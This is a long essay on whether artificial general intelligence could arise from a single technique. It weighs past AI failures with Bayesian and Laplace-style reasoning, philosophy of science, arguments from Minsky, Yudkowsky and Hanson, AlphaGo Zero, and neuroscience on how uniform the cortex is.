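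OpenCog keeps its knowledge in one large network, and several quite different methods work on it. One reasons with probabilities, one evolves small programs by trial and selection, and one decides which items deserve attention. Goertzel expects each method to help the others when they get stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy. In Wang's classification this is an integrated approach.

The results were about as modest as those of NARS. Novamente's software ran virtual pets that learned tricks from demonstrations and rewards, and later versions controlled characters in game worlds and analysed biological data. None of this approached general intelligence. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel suggested that a technological singularity could be ten years away if people really tried, and he has since complained that the work never had the steady funding it needed. Around 2020, he and his colleagues began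 rebuilding the system as Hyperon because the old software was hard to use and did not scale well.

These reasons concern resources and engineering, and they come from the person with the most invested in the design. They may well be correct, since OpenCog had a small team and irregular funding and never fully tested its theory. But if lack of money and immature software can excuse the failure of a system built from several techniques, they can also excuse the failure of one built from a single technique. If the sceptic instead treats both kinds of failure as serious evidence, then Strategic Computing and OpenCog count against combining techniques just as GPS counts against relying on one.

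## How much can a run of failures prove?

Past failures could support the conclusion that reaching AGI with a single technique is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that nobody can tell yet. People easily confuse these three conclusions, which require very different amounts of evidence.

Failures alone can never show that a single technique cannot achieve AGI. Each failed project tried one technique, on one budget, with the machines of its day. No number of such failures rules out techniques that nobody has tried, or even the same techniques on better machines, as neural networks showed in 2012. To show that something can't be done, we need an argument that covers every possible attempt. Minsky and Papert's XOR proof was such an argument, but it applied only to a precisely defined device, and "single technique" is a much vaguer class.

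Wang's point about aims and techniques is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but he then calls the question undecided, which is a much stronger claim than "not impossible". Someone could accept everything in his reply and still put a single technique's chance of success at 5%. He says almost nothing about how far the failures should lower our estimate, which is what matters to anyone choosing what to work on.

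### Which assumption failed?

An AI project tests several assumptions at once. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made the general point about physics: a theory predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the bundle is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out the logic, which for an AI project would look like this:

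1. If the technique is good enough, the designers are aiming at AGI, the computers are powerful enough and the team does its work well, then the project will produce AGI.
2. The project did not produce AGI.
3. Therefore at least one of the four assumptions in step 1 is false.

A failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, suspected that an unseen planet was responsible, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they again looked for an unseen planet, but there wasn't one. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's eventually replaced it. It was reasonable to suspect a hidden planet in both cases, and only further evidence could show whether there was one.

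This helps Wang's argument, but it doesn't make all four assumptions equally suspect. Most of the blame should go to whichever assumption was least certain beforehand. We learn little about the technique from the failure if the computers were almost certainly too weak, but blaming them afterwards is a weak excuse if everyone had good reason to think they were powerful enough.

### Putting numbers on the failures

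Let S be the claim that some single technique is enough for AGI, and suppose we start out thinking that S is as likely as not. Five independent projects then try one technique each, and all five fail. If S is false, they were bound to fail. If S is true, each had some chance p of succeeding, so the chance of five failures is (1 − p)⁵. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

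probability of S after the failures = 0.5 × (1 − p)⁵ / [0.5 × (1 − p)⁵ + 0.5 × 1]

If p is 5%, then 0.95⁵ is 0.774, and S falls to 0.387/(0.387 + 0.5), or about 44%. If p is 30%, then 0.7⁵ is 0.168, and S falls to 0.084/(0.084 + 0.5), or about 14%.

We can keep p at 30% but add a 90% chance that the computers of the time were too weak for any approach to work. If they were too weak, all five projects fail even if S is true. The chance of five failures given S becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.168, or 0.917, and the probability of S becomes 0.458/(0.458 + 0.5), or about 48%.

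The failed projects may not have been a fair sample, and a similar calculation can account for this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the techniques that would work belong to a family none of the five projects tried.

| Assumptions, if S is true | Chance of five failures | Probability of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each project had a 5% chance | 0.774 | 44% |
| Each had a 30% chance | 0.168 | 14% |
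| 30%, but perhaps nobody tried the right family | 0.584 | 37% |
| 30%, but the computers were probably too weak | 0.917 | 48% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But the table shows that the same five failures can be strong evidence against S or almost none. More failures don't necessarily add much evidence. If the computers were good enough and each project had a 30% chance of success under S, thirteen failures would take the probability of S below 1%. With the 90% chance that the computers were too weak, even a thousand more failures on the same machines wouldn't take it below 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

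For the actual projects, 5% looks too high. GPS did not learn and the perceptron had only one trainable layer, so neither was likely to produce AGI even if some other single technique would. A sceptic who thinks GPS was hopeless from the start should therefore also think that its failure is very little evidence about S.

The calculation so far compares S with its denial, but many sceptics have a more specific alternative in mind, that a combination of techniques would succeed. For simplicity, suppose that either only single-technique projects can reach AGI or only combined ones can, and that the odds start even. Suppose also that each project would have a 5% chance of success if its approach were the right one. Five single-technique failures then multiply the odds in favour of a single technique by 0.774. If five combined projects also fail, the odds in favour of a combination shrink by the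 same factor, and the odds between the two return to even.

If only two combined projects had failed, the single technique would be slightly less likely, at 46%. So a sceptic could fairly reply that fewer combined projects have failed, but would then have to count them and estimate each one's chance of success. Failures of both kinds of project also make other explanations more likely, for example that nobody has yet had the resources for either approach.

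### What the early optimists learned

The 30% row would have suited some of the founders of AI, who expected success fairly soon. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

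Not all computer scientists expected human-level AI soon. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The record of some famous predictions is also unreliable. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

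Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the earlier optimism had failed so visibly. When expert systems became fashionable in the 1980s, senior researchers warned their colleagues at a 1984 panel that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of that decade was mainly about narrow commercial programs. If he is right, most of its disappointments should not count as failed attempts at AGI.

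The experts learned mostly that AGI was much harder and would take longer than they had thought, which could be true whether it requires one technique or twenty. Their failures are strong evidence against the belief that the methods of 1960 would succeed within a couple of decades, but S doesn't depend on that belief.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of the day in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct, but notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods then in use. The argument against single techniques also extends a limit on one technique to a much larger class.

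Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful, and took the weak results in pattern recognition and translation as a reason to look for another kind of machine. In 1961 he said these tasks might need a computer in which groups of components share a function and no single component has a simple job. This sounds much like a modern neural network, though Shannon did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within the next decade or two.

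### Laplace's rule, and what counts as a try

Bayes' rule needs a value for p, and one way to get it is from the failures themselves. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out how to do this for someone who knows nothing else about the process. Treat every possible chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

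1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, we estimate the chance of success as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. After five failed projects, the next one would have a 1 in 7 chance of succeeding.

Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. This standard is demanding, and his estimate covers AGI by any method. If each year since 1956 is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

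Davidson thinks these figures are far too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would therefore have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure drops to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

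He therefore starts with a lower chance for the first trial and estimates it from how hard comparable projects have been. If that chance is 1/N, then with his usual settings the chance after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for the first year's chance is 1/300, which falls to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI. Under that choice, those failures lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, while Laplace's rule would lower it by 97%.

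The same contrast appears if we start with a 20% suspicion that AGI is impossible. With Davidson's starting value of 1/300, 64 years of failure raise that suspicion to only 23%, because we wouldn't have expected success by now anyway. The same failures raise it to 94% if we use Laplace's 1/2. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. To arrive at a very low probability, someone has to have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

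The answer depends heavily on what one compares AGI with. Davidson used four reference classes, or groups of past cases that might resemble the current one. The last column gives the result of applying his formula to each.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 as a lower bound, 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically | 0.5%, 4%, 12% |
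| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | At most 9%, or 4% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

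The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and about 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The last two estimates are higher because research and computing power were growing quickly, so more trials fall in the years before 2036.

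The starting date can make an even bigger difference. Someone who starts counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gets about 0.2% for almost any first-trial chance. Davidson points out that this treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When he weights the years by measures such as economic growth, the years before 1956 count as only 140 to 220 trials, and most of the effect of the early start disappears.

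A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, rejects the approach as useless because a "first trial" at AGI isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. This seems too harsh, because the method at least makes people state assumptions they would otherwise leave vague. But the objection does show why nobody should treat the output as a measurement. Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The method was also never meant to settle the question, since it deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, and in 2026 that leaves out a great deal.

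In one of his variations, Davidson models AGI as several independent achievements, all of which are needed. The chance of AGI is then tiny in the early years, rises for some decades and slowly falls again. If we hold the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed at 25%, needing two achievements instead of one raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. The estimate rises because early failure is less discouraging when we expect it, as we should if several things have to come together. A sceptic who thinks that intelligence has many separate parts therefore has less reason to give weight to failures in the 1960s.

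Counting trials is even harder for single techniques than for AGI in general. Neural networks before 2012 could count as one long trial, two failures and a success, or fifty-odd yearly failures. The reference class could be single-technique AGI projects, which have all failed, or AGI projects of every kind, which had also all failed by the time the single-technique projects ended. It could also be techniques that experts dismissed too early, including neural networks, which later did rather well. The sceptic's argument uses the first class, but nothing in the record makes it the obvious choice.

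### Could anything count against the unified approach?

This flexibility gives the sceptic a good reply to Wang. If a project fails, Wang can say that it had the wrong aim or the wrong technique. He could keep saying this after any number of failures, even if the unified approach were hopeless.

This problem arises partly because "some single technique is enough" is a claim that something exists, so one success would prove it and no list of failures can refute it. "Some combination is enough" has the same form, and its supporters can also say that the last project chose the wrong modules. Neither side can decisively refute the other, but people can judge how a particular line of research develops over time.

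Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, proposed a way to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw that scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and that they are often right to. Copernicus's astronomy implied that nearby stars should shift slightly as the Earth moves. Nobody saw the shift for nearly three hundred years, because telescopes weren't good enough until 1838.

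Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters protect, and a belt of secondary assumptions, which they may change when something goes wrong. In a progressive programme, the changes lead to new predictions that rival programmes don't make, and some of these come true. For example, Halley's comet returned when Newton's theory predicted it would. In a degenerating programme, the new predictions fail, or the changes only explain away failures afterwards. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters found a separate explanation for each failed prediction.

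In AI, the nearest thing to a new prediction is an ability that the builders say their technique will produce before they have seen it do so. Wang's hard core is that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and that one kind of reasoning can realise it. The particular inference rules, the way NARS manages its memory and the timetable all belong to the belt. He can revise any of these without cheating, provided that the revisions lead somewhere. A record like the following would count against a single-technique programme:

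- The builders name abilities that the core should acquire and the computing power and experience it will need. It gets both, and the abilities don't appear.
- Each new ability requires another mechanism that the original theory gave nobody reason to expect.
- Abilities that the builders once promised become optional after the system fails to acquire them.
- Combined systems acquire the same abilities first, with similar resources.

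NARS has a mixed record by this standard. Extending the same treatment of evidence from simple statements to "if–then" statements was the right kind of progress, and so was ONA's recovery of its old skill when the pole-balancing controls returned to normal. But the final stage took far longer than the few years Wang expected in 2006, and the group has turned to a language model for a job he once planned to give to the core.

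That last change isn't simply an excuse, because the 2006 plan already listed natural language among its many optional extras. But the more abilities a programme treats as optional, the fewer failures can count against it, and the less its survival proves. Wang's approach can still be tested, because he judges a system by what it can learn to do. In a fair test, researchers would give NARS plenty of computing power and varied experience, then check whether it keeps acquiring skills that nobody designed into it.

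A weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no deadline. Degenerating programmes can recover, as neural networks arguably did, and Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that no one can use a standard without a time limit to decide when to give up. That is a fair criticism if we want a rule for when to abandon an approach, but we can go back to the probabilities to decide how much to bet on it.

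Suppose that, in the case where weak computers left S at 48%, five more projects fail on much better machines. There is only a 10% chance that these machines are still too weak, and if they are adequate and S is true, each project again has a 30% chance of success. The chance of five failures given S is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.168, or about 0.25, and S falls from 48% to 19%. Weak computers were a good excuse for the early projects, but the excuse gets weaker as computers improve.

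## What other reasons are there to think intelligence needs many mechanisms?

Many researchers would expect AGI to need several techniques even if nobody had ever built GPS or a perceptron. They argue from the kinds of problem a mind has to solve, from the way evolution works, or from the brain. Blaming the early projects' failures on bad techniques or weak computers doesn't answer these arguments.

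### Different problems suit different methods

Marvin Minsky, who had proved limits on what perceptrons could compute, later argued that no single method would ever be best. He made this case in 2004 with Push Singh, a doctoral student at MIT, and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. They thought the field had split into camps, each with a technique that handled one class of problem well and did poorly at almost everything else. Each camp expected its own technique to replace most of the others.

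Minsky suggested sorting problems by how many causes affect the outcome and how much each cause matters. Whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud depends on many pixels, none of them important alone. A neural network or statistical method suits this problem because it adds up small pieces of evidence. When checking that a computer program is correct, a single changed bit can alter everything the program does, so the task calls for logic, which can trace a few causes through an intricate structure. Everyday reasoning about other people may fall in between, and there Minsky and his colleagues favoured comparison with similar past cases.

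A mind that has to deal with all of these would need several methods and some way of choosing between them. In Minsky's design, the system guesses what type of problem it faces and picks a "way to think", which is a bundle of representations, knowledge and strategies. Other processes, called critics, check for signs that the approach is failing and suggest a different one. Suppose a child wants a toy block she can't reach. Thinking about space and the length of her arm doesn't help, so she thinks about people instead and realizes that the boy next to her could pass it. If he wants the block himself, she might offer him one she doesn't need.

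This seems a good description of how people get unstuck, but it doesn't show where the ways of thinking come from. A designer could build them one by one, or a single learning rule could produce them all from experience. If a learning rule produced them, the mind would have many methods even though it was built with a single technique.

Minsky knew about this possibility, which he called a "baby machine". He thought nobody knew how to build one yet, because the attempts so far had started with inadequate schemes for learning new things, but he didn't consider the idea unsound. That was a judgement about the state of the art in 2004, so later progress could overturn it. His way of sorting problems is also dated. Even at the time, he and his colleagues admitted that statistical methods had succeeded at parsing sentences, where rules used to be the norm, and people now use neural networks for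 programming and mathematics as well.

Wang objects to combining methods because messages from different modules will not have consistent meanings. Say a vision module labels an object "cup" with a score of 0.8, and a planning module has to determine whether tea can be poured into it. The score may only mean that the picture looks more like a cup than like anything else the vision module has learned to name, which is different from an 80% chance that the object holds liquid. If ten modules all exchange data directly, somebody has to reconcile the messages between 45 pairs of modules. NARS avoids the problem by attaching the same two measures, calculated from evidence, to every belief.

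Minsky and his colleagues considered having all the modules communicate in simplified English. This would cut the number of translations to ten, but it wouldn't settle what the 0.8 means. Wang's objection is a good one, but it only shows that combining methods is hard. If intelligence does need many methods, whoever builds AGI will have to combine them despite the difficulty.

### Methods that help one another

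The cognitive synergy that Goertzel hopes for in OpenCog requires more than switching between methods, because the methods have to help each other partway through a problem. A logic process searching for a proof soon has far too many possible next steps. A process that manages attention can narrow these down to steps that use recently useful facts. A process that evolves small programs spends most of its time testing bad candidates, and the logic process can use existing knowledge to estimate which ones are worth testing.

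GPS also struggled with too many possibilities, so the problem is real. But the claim that these particular methods help each other overcome it needs to be tested. The obvious test is to run each method alone and then all of them together, with the same computing power, to see whether the combination solves problems that none of them could solve separately. OpenCog's modest record doesn't show this happening anywhere near the scale that general intelligence would require.

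Goertzel attributes the modest results to synergy being "tricky". He argues that a system with most of its parts in place may show only a small fraction of the final ability, because each part depends on the missing ones. This could well be true, but it also means that someone funding the project would have no good way to tell from disappointing results whether the design is nearly complete or wrong.

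### Physics envy

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticizes the search for a single technique. He thinks AI suffered from "physics envy". Physicists keep finding simple laws underneath complicated phenomena, and AI researchers hoped to do the same for the mind. One group would announce that brains are parallel, another that minds use deduction, and each would expect the rest of intelligence to follow. Yudkowsky considers this search central to AI's earlier failures and admits he is biased against it.

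Yudkowsky also thinks it made researchers wasteful. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considers its results significant, though controversial, but later projects hardly reused the idea. He suggests that the field treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when researchers could have treated it as a useful tool.

Instead of a single principle, Yudkowsky proposes a system of parts that depend on each other, which he compares to organs. A heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body. It isn't specialized for hunting, and losing it would kill a person, not just make them a slightly worse hunter. He likewise expects the parts of a mind to do internal jobs for one another, so a mind need not have a separate part for each outward skill.

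He illustrates this by asking the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. When he tried it himself, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and he thinks that getting there took several steps:

1. Something picked out shape as the relevant feature of "triangular", rather than colour or the thickness of the lines.
2. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so something turned the triangle into a pyramid.
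3. The image brought with it the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass, and that sharp glass cuts.
4. Something rounded off the edges.

He estimates that all of this took less than a second, and it drew on concepts, visual imagery and memory. He offers it as an illustration, not as evidence, because people can't observe most of what their minds do. It vividly illustrates the case for interacting functions, but Wang would point out that whether each function needs its own mechanism is a separate question.

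Yudkowsky is more careful about past failures than many who share his conclusion. Early AI programs had no senses, and he counts their failure as a reason to think that senses matter. But he calls "we tried it and it didn't work" far too general an argument, because it would apply equally well to AI that doesn't walk on two legs. It takes a specific account of what the missing part does to make the argument persuasive. Anyone who says that intelligence needs many mechanisms should likewise name a mechanism and explain what would go wrong without it.

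One of his own examples can be used against his view. He imagines researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build an "expert system" for it by storing facts, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. To cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, they would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about eighteen billion billion. A short procedure that works on the individual digits can add every pair, but researchers who didn't know it might well conclude that arithmetic is an enormous collection of separate pieces of knowledge.

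Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that AI researchers had left out lower levels of organisation, though he concedes that the analogy is somewhat unfair. But the example also shows that a simple low-level process can produce what looks like endless variety at a higher level. Supporters of a single technique believe intelligence works this way.

### What evolution tends to build

Yudkowsky takes much of his picture of intelligence from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In a 1992 passage he quotes, they say that a simple theory is often a good sign in physics, but that studying an organism is more like taking apart an unfamiliar machine that may contain many very different components. They add that evolution has no special tendency to produce designs that are "simple and general".

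Natural selection spreads a new part only if it is useful straight away, given the parts that are already common. Suppose an eye needs five parts, each of which depends on a different gene, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that an animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so a gene that only helps animals with complete eyes would hardly ever help. One part therefore has to become common before selection can build on it. Because selection can't plan ahead or start again with a cleaner design, the additions pile up over millions of years.

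Cosmides looked for signs of such specialised parts in human reasoning, using a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. In Cosmides's experiments, published in 1989, people did better when the rule concerned a social bargain. One rule said that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face, and the story made cassava a privilege that men had to earn. About three quarters of people correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo.

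The logical form is the same in both puzzles, so a purely formal reasoner should do equally well on both. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak instead attributed such results to general rules that people learn about permissions and obligations. Dan Sperber and colleagues changed the story so that the right cards seemed relevant, and people then scored highly even on rules that didn't involve cheating. The experiments show that content affects reasoning, but they don't show that a separate mechanism evolved for each kind of content.

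Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right about people, their argument concerns what evolution is likely to build. Engineers work differently, as Yudkowsky himself says. They can plan several new parts at once and add something now because it will be useful later. He calls evolution a useful inspiration and a dangerous template. So the evolutionary argument is a good reason to expect a complicated brain, but only a weak reason to think every intelligent machine must be as complicated.

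### A small set of shared parts

Nicholas Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist, also started from evolution and reached a different conclusion in 2006. People can think about aeroplanes, parliaments and stock markets, none of which existed when the human brain took its present form. Evolution is too slow to have produced new mechanisms for thinking about them, so people must use older ones, which probably evolved for dealing with physical objects and other people.

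This led him to the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which is that once a machine can solve a certain fairly small set of problems well, the rest of human-level intelligence will be comparatively easy to add. He first guessed that these problems were reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.

Some of his evidence comes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who noticed that language describes very different subjects with the same few patterns. A person goes from the door to the window, a class goes from eight o'clock to nine, money goes from one owner to another, and someone goes from sober to drunk. In each case something moves along a path, literally or figuratively. Cassimatis tested the idea by building a program that parsed sentences using only mechanisms from a model of how infants reason about physical objects. This showed that two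 dissimilar subjects can share mechanisms. But parsing is only one ability, and under his hypothesis almost all the others would follow.

Cassimatis thought that his short list of problems needed several kinds of algorithm, not a single technique. He shared Wang's worry that modules which only pass messages can't influence each other's inner workings. In his Polyscheme architecture, every specialist module performs the same few basic operations, such as drawing an inference, setting a subgoal, imagining an alternative situation or checking whether two objects are the same. Each module may perform them in its own way, for example with a neural network or a set of rules. Because the modules share these operations, they can cooperate at each step instead of only exchanging finished answers.

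If Cassimatis is right, intelligence needs fewer separate mechanisms than the sceptic thinks, but Wang might still be wrong to hope that one kind is enough. Anyone who considers only "one" and "very many" would miss this possibility.

### What AlphaGo Zero added

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a different reason for expecting complexity. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their online debate, begun in late 2008, about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else. Hanson points to Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools didn't make the team hugely productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson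 doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argues that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ideas.

The argument concerns how much detail intelligence needs, not how many techniques, and a single technique could include thousands of small improvements. But it does count against the hope that a simple core, once discovered, would provide most of what intelligence requires.

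In October 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network for both jobs and learned only by playing against itself, as follows:

1. For each position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who will probably win.
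2. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, concentrating on promising lines, and arrives at a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays the game out against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to the choices made by the search, and its predictions closer to the actual result.

A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. After three days the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

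Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding it all and simplifying the design. He argues that this shouldn't have happened if accumulated knowledge and specialised components were as important as Hanson believed. He agrees that AlphaGo Zero is not a general intelligence.

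Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero had added one more tool to the many simple, general ones in computer science that already beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers have had such tools for decades and still combine them in complicated ways to solve most problems, so he saw little reason to think that this one, or the next, would be the last they needed. He thought the complexity of strong systems with broad abilities would be much better evidence of how many mechanisms intelligence needs than the simplicity of a system that plays Go.

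Hanson's point seems stronger on generality. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of practice games at almost no risk, so a method that succeeds there may achieve little in medicine or politics. But Yudkowsky identified a real change, because AlphaGo Zero made a whole layer of hand-built knowledge unnecessary. If that kept happening on broader tasks, Hanson's list of small tools would seem less relevant.

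Whether AlphaGo Zero used one technique is also debatable. It had one learning rule, but it combined a network with look-ahead search and was much weaker without the search. DeepMind gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone a rating of 3,055. The standard Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and with a gap this large, the weaker player would win about one game in 200,000. Someone who favors combining methods could reasonably claim AlphaGo Zero as a success for that approach.

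### Has Yudkowsky changed his mind?

Yudkowsky's position in 2017 sounds rather unlike his attack on simplicity in 2002, and he had revised part of the older view by 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says he had thought he was writing about AI when he was really writing about human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, a reader of the 2002 paper, had pointed out that it described the levels of organisation in human thought and never proposed different ones for a machine. Yudkowsky answered at the time that a completely alien design would be too hard for people to understand while building it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse, and compared it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because one doesn't understand flight.

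In 2021 he went further, saying that progress in AI had been more extreme than the position he had defended against Hanson, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise. He has also told people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and called his writing from 2002 and 2003 borderline.

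So he has given up the assumption that AI needs anything like the human set of parts, and he now thinks that simple designs can do more than he expected. That doesn't commit him to thinking that a simple design will achieve AGI, and he could still believe that the human mind is a collection of specialised systems. But the 2002 paper no longer represents his opinion about what machines require.

### Is the cortex one mechanism?

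One reader of the 2017 exchange found Hanson more convincing but named two things that would change his mind: AI systems that kept gaining abilities without becoming more complex, and a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform. No such consensus exists, but some neuroscientists have argued for a similar view of the brain.

Most of the discussion concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people use for seeing, planning and speaking. Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered in the 1950s that cells in a narrow column through the cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus. In 1978 he proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex processes sight because it receives signals from the eyes, and would have processed sound if it had been connected to the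 ears.

The anatomy partly supports him. Most of the cortex has six layers with a similar pattern of connections. However, the layer that receives most of the incoming signals is hard to make out in the motor cortex, and neurons in the main visual area of primates are packed far more densely than those in neighbouring areas.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published a direct test of Mountcastle's idea. They operated on newborn ferrets, whose brains are still very immature, so that on one side of the brain nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. They left the other side intact. Once the ferrets had grown up, the researchers trained them to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During this training, the light appeared only where the normal side of the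 brain would process it.

When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. If the auditory cortex could only produce hearing, they should have treated the light as a sound. They still chose the spout for lights after the researchers destroyed the remaining visual pathway on that side, but they stopped responding reliably to those lights once the auditory cortex was destroyed too. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision. A companion study by Jitendra Sharma and colleagues found that the rewired cortex had developed a map of line directions like the one in visual cortex, but less orderly.

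This is good evidence that incoming signals do much to determine what a piece of cortex becomes, though the blurrier vision and untidy map suggest that they don't determine everything. Seeing and hearing both involve finding patterns in sensory signals, so the result also doesn't show that auditory cortex could have learned to plan a journey.

Studies of people blind from an early age provide similar evidence. Their visual cortex responds to touch and speech. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed in 1997 that disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes errors in reading Braille, so it seems to contribute to the task.

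### The case against a flexible cortex

In *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined ten famous studies in which a brain area seemed to take on a new function after injury or the loss of a sense, and argued that none of them shows that it did. They think the seemingly new function is usually an old one that had been too weak to notice.

For example, after a monkey loses a finger, the patch of cortex that used to respond to it begins to respond to the fingers beside it. The loss strengthens signals that were already there, rather than letting the neighbouring fingers take over vacant cortex. Makin's group numbed one finger in human volunteers and found that its patch had been carrying information about the neighbouring fingers all along.

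A 2025 study by Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues supports the criticism. They scanned three people before and after an arm amputation, in some cases for up to five years. According to the textbook account, the brain area for the lips should spread into the area for the missing hand, but it didn't. When the participants tried to move their missing fingers, their brain activity closely matched their scans from before surgery. The group was small, but comparing each person with their own earlier scans is much better than comparing amputees with other people.

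These results make it hard to believe that an adult's cortex is general-purpose material. They are weaker evidence about whether it started out that way. A uniform learning mechanism could shape an area in early life and leave it largely fixed afterwards, and the ferrets had their operation just after birth. Makin and Krakauer's explanation might even slightly support Mountcastle's view, since an area with weak connections to many functions must be able to use more than one kind of signal.

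The specialised regions seen in brain scans are also ambiguous evidence that intelligence needs many mechanisms, because at least some specialisation is a product of experience. People and monkeys, for example, have a region that responds strongly to faces. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys that had grown up without seeing a face because their carers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face regions, though they did develop regions that respond to hands. Finding a specialised region in an adult brain therefore doesn't prove that it began with its own mechanism.

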